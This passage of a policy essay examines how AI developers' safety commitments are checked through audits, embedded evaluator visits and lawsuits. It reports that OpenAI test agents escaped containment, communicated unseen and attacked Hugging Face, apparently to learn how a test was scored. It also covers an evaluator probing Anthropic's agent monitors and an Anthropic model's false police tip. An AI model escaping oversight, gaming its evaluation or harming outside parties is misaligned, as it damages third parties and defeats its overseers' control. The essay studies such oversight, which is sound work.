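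The lack of agreed standards is a more serious problem. There are no widely accepted criteria for deciding whether a frontier model is safe enough, and a developer could reasonably object to failing a test that the auditor had just invented. There has been more progress on how to conduct an evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a standard called AEF-1 that covers access, independence and what evaluators must disclose. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, aims to build shared approaches to evaluation. Ten governments and government bodies contributed to it. Desai also describes a new service that combines an established review of companies' controls with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter.

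These standards would help outsiders judge whether an auditor had done a competent job, but they wouldn't help decide how much risk a developer may take. Auditors can start by checking facts, such as whether a filter blocks the requests a developer says it blocks. Someone with public authority should probably decide what level of risk is acceptable, since most of the people exposed to it have no say in hiring the auditor.

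Audits also give more people access to secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that outside parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping sensitive files on their own premises, logging what auditors open, and dividing the most sensitive material among several people. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and security firms they hire to attack their systems. Some newer tools let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions, but so far researchers have tried this only on small models outside commercial use. Leaks are not a strong objection to an AAL-1 audit, which doesn't need the weights.

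Supporters of audits also worry about false assurance. An AAL-1 auditor might report that it found no evidence of dangerous hacking ability in three weeks of testing, and a newspaper could easily shorten this to "independent auditors clear model". Stating the assurance level and what the audit excluded would help careful readers, such as insurers and regulators, more than the general public.

Brundage and colleagues also propose certificates that lapse when something important changes, such as the model or its filters. This would deal with outdated findings better than a warning in the report, provided the auditor could detect the change. Employees can also mislead an auditor by staying silent because they fear retaliation or want to protect the value of their shares. Homewood and colleagues suggest private interviews, anonymous surveys and whistleblower protections.

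### Secret breaches and open rewrites

In the earlier inequality, the developer gains $4 billion by proceeding and would lose $5 billion in reputation if caught. It has good reason to break its rule secretly, because outsiders would catch it only 30 percent of the time. Suppose an audit raises that chance to 95 percent, and 90 percent of the people who matter to the company would notice if it openly rewrote the rule. The table gives the developer's average net gain from each choice, where keeping the rule gives 0.

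| Gain from proceeding | Break the rule secretly, no audit | Break it secretly, with an audit | Rewrite it openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 6.5 | 3.25 | 3.5 |

Without an audit, the developer secretly breaks the rule in both cases. With an audit, it keeps the rule when the gain is 4 but openly rewrites it when the gain is 8. The public then learns of the change, but the safeguard is still lost. Delaying a release until the developer is compliant has the same problem, since the developer can comply by deleting the rule it broke.

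An auditor could increase the reputational damage from rewriting an SDF by reporting on the changes. It would compare the old and new texts, say whether the latest model would have failed under the old one, and check the company's stated reason against dated test results and board papers. In the biology example, the auditor might find that the developer raised the threshold from 70 to 80 percent a week after the model scored 71. If such a finding doubled the reputational loss from the rewrite to 10, the expected loss would be 9, and an open rewrite would no longer be worthwhile even with a gain of 8. Breaking the rule secretly would still bring a net gain of 3.25, so the developer would keep to its rule only if the loss from being caught also rose from 5 to about 8.5. An auditor who found the company's reason genuine could reduce the reputational damage from a good revision, so companies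 would have less reason to cling to outdated tests.

If an audit tests against an outside standard, the developer can't change that standard by editing its own SDF. If a law or an accreditation body required tests of biological risk to include web search and repeated attempts, the model would still score 88 percent whatever threshold the company had chosen. But if the standard were based on common industry practice, developers could weaken it together, as with the EU's "state-of-the-art" test.

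Audits of several developers could also limit the use of competitor clauses. At present, OpenAI would have to judge a rival's safeguards mostly from what the rival publishes. An independent audit might show that those safeguards were better than they looked, which would remove OpenAI's grounds for invoking its clause.

Certificates that lapse could give these checks some force. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, and an auditor could include the current version of the SDF among them. A developer that dropped a safeguard from its SDF would then lose its certificate until an auditor had examined the new version. If insurers or government buyers required a valid certificate, a developer that openly rewrote its SDF would lose contracts as well as reputation.

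## What outside reviewers found inside AI companies

Charnock and colleagues point out that outside testers typically reach a model only through an external connection. They can learn what the model does, but not how the developer's staff use it, what permissions they give it or who responds when a monitor raises an alarm. An embedded assessment is meant to cover these things by giving evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Developers have hosted only a few so far, and METR took part in most of them.

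### Starting with documents

METR first reviewed Anthropic's written case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions. METR acknowledged that its methods would not have held up against a developer trying to game the review. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it generally presented its evidence clearly.

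METR was harsher in May, when it reviewed what Anthropic's February Risk Report said about AI speeding up AI research. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used its models, but METR thought the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions made it little help in judging the overall risk.

That report contained no specific redactions for METR to judge. But METR noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal tests, and only summarised the results. A company can withhold evidence from readers without redacting anything, by leaving it out of the report. A reviewer who works only from documents can spot a weak argument but has little chance of noticing missing evidence.

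### Three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks on their own. METR reports that the employee found several novel vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues call this work the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

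The visit was well worth three weeks of one person's time, since the reviewer found several flaws that Anthropic's own staff had missed. We don't know how many remain, but there are probably more, because a newcomer found these quickly and the visit covered only part of the monitoring.

METR was also running a broader pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk that agents working inside these companies might deliberately cause harm. The companies let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Each company then decided which of its non-public evidence METR could publish, but METR said the companies had no editorial control. It also said that any redactions important to its conclusions are marked in the text.

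The assessment window closed on March 16, four months before OpenAI's agents attacked another company. It is unreasonable to expect a one-month review to cover what a developer runs the following summer, which is a large part of the argument for longer visits.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face's live systems. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August to investigate how the agents behaved.

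In August, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed were isolated had been communicating, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

The investigators, Charnock and colleagues, report that they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The findings therefore deserve some caution, but they gave the public an account that OpenAI had not written.

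The attack changed what developers were willing to offer. Dario Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support.

### Eleven weeks on the speed of research

METR's longest visit ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the visit was staffed by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. That makes roughly 27 person-weeks of work, nine times as much as the March visit. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of the company's models.

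METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR's main public evidence was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index of AI capabilities from the research group Epoch AI.

| Measure | Pace compared with March 2024–October 2025 |
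|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI scores, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

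METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. On a simple reading, AI would then account for 0.7 of the 0.9 increase over Anthropic's old pace, and without AI the company would be moving at about 1.2 times that pace. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

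Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies a far larger speed-up in researchers' labour. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. AI progress comes from better methods and more computing power. If computing power grows at its usual rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better methods depend on both researchers' labour and experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain but points out that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

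Much of this would have been hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could still argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old rate. Unreleased models' scores make that much harder to believe. He also says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If so, the visit changed their minds, which is decent evidence that they learned something from it.

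### What Anthropic took out

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement about redactions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could say that it had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

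Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace could help its rivals do the same, which is the outcome people worried about the acceleration most want to avoid. A company would also want to keep such an account secret for commercial reasons, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thought they were an acceptable trade-off for getting the report.

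The redactions matter most for the claim that AI caused most of the speed-up, because METR's reasons for it are among the missing parts, as Cotra notes. Readers can examine the test scores behind the figure of 1.9, but they have to take the 80 percent figure largely on trust. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. News reports tend to drop the remaining caveats. AP (2026) summed up the finding as Anthropic developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", which is broader than a claim about well-specified tasks.

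The spring pilot, which involved four companies and concerned the control of AI agents, left out little that mattered. The autumn assessment had more staff time and better access, but the public was less able to check its report because it concerned the pace of research, which is close to a trade secret.

### The August Risk Report and a factor of two

METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

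*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of the August report with the differently worded private version, which METR had read. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

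The public sentence was true on Anthropic's central estimate, but it understated the acceleration because readers would assume the figure was well below two, when the company thought it was barely below two. Only someone with both versions could have noticed this, and it may be the clearest case so far of an outside reviewer catching something the public could not.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 also mattered under Anthropic's own rules, because a doubling is part of its AI research threshold. If Anthropic had concluded in August that it had crossed the threshold, the RSP might have required a full outside review of that report. This doesn't prove that Anthropic chose the wording to avoid that review, since it had already given METR the private version.

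### Does meeting the threshold trigger an outside review?

In version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic says it will "work toward" comprehensive, public outside reviews of its Risk Reports. A review is required when a report covers "highly capable" models and is "significantly redacted". On November 10, Anthropic said it had met its AI research threshold. Whether it must now commission a review depends on how those two terms apply.

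A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the AI research threshold. Anthropic would meet that threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if it were to "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI. In the RSP's example of doubling, if a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind AI ninefold, a year at double the pace would multiply it 81-fold.

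Anthropic based its November statement on its overall pace and its forecasts, not on any one model. It could therefore argue that none of its current models is highly capable and that the duty will begin with a later one. This argument has some merit, because the definition refers to a model that crosses the threshold, and a forecast about future models is an odd basis for reclassifying current ones.

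But the argument fits badly with the rest of the policy. The RSP says the threshold is "intended to reflect" its definition of highly capable models, and it explicitly counts an expected doubling. If a doubled pace didn't make any model highly capable, that half of the threshold would not trigger a review. It makes more sense to say that the models driving the acceleration cross the threshold when the company's pace does.

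The duty also applies only to Risk Reports. Anthropic published the August Risk Report before it reached its November conclusion, so the duty probably doesn't cover that report. Nor does it cover METR's assessment, however heavily redacted, because that is not a Risk Report. Read literally, the duty also excludes the separate analyses that Anthropic must publish when it releases a much more capable model or finds that an internal one poses much greater risks. The next Risk Report is due by February 2027.

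That report would count as significantly redacted if it left out so much that a reader "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". Apparently, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the LTBT can each decide whether it does. If Anthropic withholds the same kind of evidence that it removed from METR's assessment, it would be hard to deny that the report is significantly redacted. At least 200 employees will receive the unredacted version and could object if nobody acted.

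So Anthropic should have to commission a full review of its next Risk Report unless it publishes much more of the evidence, which would also be a good result. But an outsider can't enforce this reading, because the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the "judgment calls on policy interpretation" and the company could revise the definitions before February. The LTBT could settle the matter more simply, because it may request an outside review of any Risk Report whether or not the clause applies.

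The terms of a compulsory review are fairly strong. The LTBT must approve the reviewer, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or depend entirely on working with AI companies. Anthropic sends the report within a week of giving it to the board and asks for public comments within 30 days. It may hold back only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewer must also say whether the redactions in the public version strike a reasonable balance and whether they affect any disagreement with Anthropic.

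METR's November review did some of this, but only for one section, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information from it. Under the clause, reviewers could publish anything that isn't confidential. The two arrangements might differ little in practice, because Anthropic considers the evidence about the pace of research confidential.

The third party that does Anthropic's yearly compliance review could check whether the company commissioned an outside review when it had to. But the third party would first have to decide whether to accept Anthropic's interpretation of "highly capable".

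### Seven choices for a host and its reviewers

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and its evaluators have to settle before an embedded assessment.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Monitoring of internal agents; their permissions and security controls; model alignment | All three at a minimum |
| How to gather information | Systems, staff, documents | All three, on a par with employees who do similar work |
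| How long | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| When | At the developer's choice, periodically, after an event, or unannounced | Extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| On what terms | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agree all of these in advance |
| What to publish | Nothing, a statement that it happened, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
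| Where to take concerns | Nowhere formal, a senior employee, the board, or government | A named senior employee, then the board; eventually government for the worst cases |

Under the proposal, evaluators would get any additional information they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to explain. The developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive details, but could not redact findings merely because they look bad. It would also publish its plan for responding to the recommendations.

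Continuous access is the most demanding of these proposals and probably the most valuable. It would let evaluators check whether a fix still works a month later. But developers have reason to worry about secrets, because people who work in an office overhear things unrelated to their assignment. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervision, separate work areas and waiting periods before an evaluator can take certain jobs.

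### OpenAI's first phase

OpenAI began setting its terms for assessors soon after Altman's promise. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the four areas and seven principles OpenAI published in September, including time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish them. On November 16, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

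| Assessor | Subject | Announced terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers; will publish some findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within that run; a test of OpenAI's monitors may follow |
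| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

If Apollo's six people work full-time, they will do nearly four times as much work as METR did at Anthropic in the autumn. The range of subjects is also wider than in any earlier visit. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the programme and its choice of partners, but says the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

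The dispute rules are among the better parts. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can go from its contact person to OpenAI's executives and then to the SSC, or raise a concern with the committee directly. OpenAI decides on every request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so each refusal will slightly embarrass the company.

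OpenAI screens and approves each member of Transluce's team, and its protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. Some vetting is unavoidable for people who will handle secrets, but it also gives OpenAI a say in who judges it. Transluce takes no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and desk space. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down.

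The publication rules are more restrictive. OpenAI sees Transluce's report before publication and can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish any results about such models. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so the public won't see results about the kind of model that prompted the review. The SSC will get the complete findings.

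Apollo Research also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says that her team routinely ignores an alarm. Apollo could look for proof in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If Apollo found no proof and OpenAI declined to confirm the claim, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but not repeat what the engineer had said. This rule keeps rumours out of the reports, but it also weakens the main reason for interviewing staff, which is that they know things that are never logged.

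Employees may hesitate to talk to assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors contacted by someone OpenAI hasn't pre-approved must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

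OpenAI follows the recommendations of Charnock and colleagues well on escalation and passably on publication, but falls furthest short on access and duration. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its own work as essential. If Apollo uses that right freely, readers will at least know how far to trust its conclusions.

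### Depending on an invitation

Each of these reviews happened because a company agreed to it, and the company could decline the next one. In the Gujarat trial, auditors softened their reports partly to keep clients who paid them. METR doesn't take fees from Anthropic, but it needs access. METR says AI companies have also let it use their models for free, which it relies on for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Losing that free use would make much of an evaluator's work harder.

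Some evidence suggests that METR hasn't held back criticism. In May it told Anthropic that a Risk Report didn't support its own conclusion, and in August Anthropic gave it access for eleven weeks and showed it more than before. METR publicly criticized Anthropic after the second visit too. But this evidence comes from METR's work with one company, at a time when Anthropic was publicly championing embedded evaluators and would have looked foolish refusing access. A developer that had made no such public commitment might react differently.

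Apollo Research has already worked with OpenAI, its host, on testing the company's methods for preventing models from scheming. That experience will help its team get oriented quickly, but it may also make the team slower to question an approach it knows well.

None of the visits would reliably catch a developer that set out to deceive the reviewers. The developers chose the subject and the dates, and they usually controlled which data the reviewers saw. Under the assurance levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues, only much longer and more intrusive audits seriously look for such deception. The visits are better suited to finding optimistic wording and honest mistakes, such as the flaws in Anthropic's monitoring.

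The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees that legislators should want to see METR's full report. Congress wouldn't need Anthropic's invitation to issue a subpoena, but it would mostly get existing records, whereas METR found the flaws in Anthropic's monitoring by attacking the system while it was running.

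## Complaints and lawsuits alleging broken safety promises

A lawsuit also doesn't need the developer's consent, and it can compel testimony as well as documents. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework. In November, California sued OpenAI to hold it to its safety promises. No court has yet found that OpenAI broke a promise in either case.

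### A dispute over when a safeguard applies

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. The dispute concerns what Fortune (2026) called "safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment", which are meant for models that might work against OpenAI's own staff.

The Midas Project read the framework as requiring these safeguards for any model rated High for cybersecurity. It alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that it needs the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability.

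OpenAI had already given this interpretation in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and "could give the impression" that the safeguards applied regardless of the model's level of autonomy, and promised to make the intended meaning more explicit in future versions.

Whether OpenAI broke the rule depends largely on which reading of it is right. OpenAI had been monitoring its internal use of Codex for five months, but wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal risks because it didn't work in real time. If the rule applied, OpenAI had apparently not met it.

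OpenAI's reading makes some sense as safety policy, since a model that can hack but loses track of long tasks is less likely to carry out a sabotage plan. But OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and expert judgement. Elsewhere in the system card, it wrote that the model's hacking results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw the model keep making progress after tens of hours of work. This evidence makes OpenAI's confidence harder to justify, though it doesn't prove that the model had the autonomy the company had in mind.

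OpenAI treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. It did not apply the same caution to autonomy, even though its tests of that ability were weaker. If it had, it might have needed the safeguards even under its own reading of the framework. However, punishing a company that rates a model High as a precaution could discourage it from doing so again.

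Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. That criticism is fair because OpenAI wrote the text and had almost ten months to fix it.

Nolan reported that the California attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public ruling on the wording seems to have followed. Fortune reported that after the Hugging Face breach in July, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard.

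The dispute shows that a developer may be able to weaken a rule without rewriting it. SB 53 requires a company to publish and justify a material modification, but OpenAI presented its statement as a clarification of what it had always meant. SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements but not the duty to follow the SDF, so a company that sincerely misreads its own rule could still break the law. But a judge might hesitate to fine a company over an unclear sentence.

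### What California alleges

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) explains that the first prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the second covers interference with rights shared by a community or a substantial number of people.

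California alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. The state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI violated its own internal policies, in particular by failing to implement the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for (Headwaters Wire, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*, 2026).

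Some of the allegations may be easy to prove, because OpenAI's chief scientist had already told reporters that the company wasn't monitoring the model involved. Whether OpenAI knew the risk and misled people about it is a separate question.

The state's most striking allegation is that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both counts use the same definition, OpenAI disclosed roughly a third of the incidents. But the definitions may differ, since an agent that briefly reaches a forbidden website and one that breaks into another company could each count as a loss of control. OpenAI may also have found some incidents after it published its list. A court would need the underlying records to know whether OpenAI hid anything important.

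Bonta subpoenaed those records on September 30, but the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

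He has a point about the industry. A separate lawsuit by advocacy groups, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites reports that an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. That is a reason for California to examine the other developers too, though it doesn't excuse OpenAI if it misled the public. Bonta's office said in the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

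### Why the state may have preferred older laws

The complaint's caption doesn't cite SB 53, and news accounts describe only unfair competition and nuisance claims. The state could still rely on SB 53, because a plaintiff can generally use a breach of another law to show that a business practice was "unlawful". But the state doesn't seem to be suing directly under SB 53, which would be the first such claim.

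The older laws avoid several difficulties with SB 53. Under SB 53, the state would have to argue about what OpenAI's SDF required, and OpenAI could reply that it meant something else. SB 53's ban on misleading statements also mainly concerns catastrophic risk, and the Hugging Face attack was far below that scale. Unfair competition law also applies to misleading statements about ordinary risks, whether the statements appear in a compliance document, a voluntary framework or a blog post.

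To win its nuisance claim, the state must show that OpenAI's conduct unreasonably interfered with the public's rights, but it doesn't have to show that OpenAI made a promise. OpenAI could reply that the agents mainly harmed one company, which said that the attackers had accessed five customer datasets. California argues that the danger extends to anything connected to the internet. A judge may be reluctant to treat the risk of future attacks as a nuisance, so this claim looks less certain to succeed than the one about misleading statements.

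General laws may also be safer from federal preemption than a law written specifically for AI developers. But a case brought under them may not settle what SB 53 requires, including whether a company can choose the meaning of an ambiguous rule after releasing a model.

### Small fines and large gains

For a hypothetical developer with $50 billion in annual sales, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation equals about ten and a half minutes of sales.

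That fine is tiny compared with what a developer can gain by breaking a rule. In the earlier example, a company skips four weeks of promised outside testing. If the new model accounts for a fifth of its revenue, releasing it four weeks early brings in about $770 million. The true gain is smaller, because some customers would otherwise have bought the old model or waited, but even 1% of $770 million would exceed the fine.

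California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation:

| One violation is | Assumed number | Maximum for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| An undisclosed loss of control | 53 | $265,000 |
| Any loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| A customer who received a misleading statement | 1 million | $5 billion |

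The $5 billion penalty in the last row would matter even to a very large developer. But the state would have to prove the violations, and a court might count each statement once rather than once per customer, or set a much lower penalty per customer. A company deciding whether to keep a rule would therefore give the $5 billion less weight.

### Court orders, documents and profits

An injunction could affect OpenAI more than a fine. Suppose a judge ordered the company not to test models with advanced hacking abilities unless it monitored them in real time. OpenAI couldn't drop this requirement by publishing a new framework, as it could with a commitment in a voluntary SDF. It would need the court's consent to change the order, and could face contempt proceedings if it ignored it.

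An order that stays useful is hard to write, because one that specified today's monitoring tools might lock in tools that next year's models can evade. The court could instead require OpenAI to have independent experts approve its testing controls and any later changes to them, which would give the court the expertise it lacks. Unless the court grants an early order, OpenAI could also train several generations of models before a trial.

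Discovery, lawyers' power to demand evidence before a trial, might matter sooner. The state could question employees under oath and seek drafts, test results and messages, and a judge could penalise OpenAI for refusing. Investigators could then check what the company knew before the attack and why it left the model unmonitored. They could also check whether OpenAI had always meant "in conjunction with" or settled on that explanation shortly before the release.

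The public might not see much of the evidence produced in discovery, because courts can keep trade secrets and security details confidential. Discovery can also make employees wary of putting concerns in writing, which would be harmful at a company that needs candid internal reports. Lawyers at a developer facing several lawsuits may well advise staff to write less.

The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. This remedy directly reduces the benefit of breaking a rule. In the earlier example, a developer that gains $8 billion by proceeding would keep the rule only if the legal cost exceeded $3 billion. A 40 percent chance of surrendering the full $8 billion would be enough, because the expected cost is $3.2 billion.

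But the state has to trace the profits to the violation. The model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, so the state might have to show that careless testing saved money or brought a later product to market sooner. A developer that spends most of its income on computing may also report little profit. Surrendering profits would work better in a case like that of GPT-5.3-Codex, where the company sells the model it allegedly released without the required safeguard.

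### Other states and private plaintiffs

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. The suit has ten counts and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure, PPC Land (2026) reported. The state accuses the company of concealing serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). At least eight states had sued OpenAI over alleged harms from its chatbot by the time California filed its case in November, according to Boone.

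These cases mostly concern harm to users, such as dangerous medical advice, so they won't show how courts interpret SDFs. Florida's attempt to hold Altman personally liable is still relevant, because OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on whether a model's safeguards are good enough. An executive may worry more about a modest personal judgment than about a large one against the company.

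On November 12, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported that the groups want to halt further AI development. Private plaintiffs under this law generally have to show that they lost money or property, though California's attorney general does not. The groups are also asking for far more than enforcement of a safety promise, so a judge could reject their case without deciding whether developers must keep their commitments.

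### Could liability and insurance reward kept promises?

In a negligence case, an injured person argues that a company failed to take reasonable care. If the company broke its own safety rule, that would be useful evidence against it, while following a demanding rule would help its defence. This gives a developer a reason to keep its commitments even when no regulator is monitoring it. Following a weak SDF should help it less, because the court can ask what a careful developer would have done.

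Insurers could reflect the value of a safeguard in a developer's yearly premium. Suppose an insurer covers up to $500 million in damage from cyberattacks by a developer's agents. It estimates the chance of a full payout at 4 percent a year without real-time monitoring and 1 percent with it. Monitoring would then cut expected claims from $20 million to $5 million a year, so the insurer could offer a discount of up to $15 million. It could also require an audit and make monitoring a condition of the cover. If the developer dropped the safeguard, it would lose the discount or the cover.

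The same policy would do little to prevent a catastrophe. If better safeguards cut the yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster from 0.2 to 0.1 percent, they would reduce the expected damage by $500 million a year, but the insurer's expected payout by only $500,000. The developer would have to pay for damage above the policy limit, but only until its assets ran out. According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint, Anthropic warned in its November share prospectus that the whole insurance industry combined may be unable to underwrite the risk.

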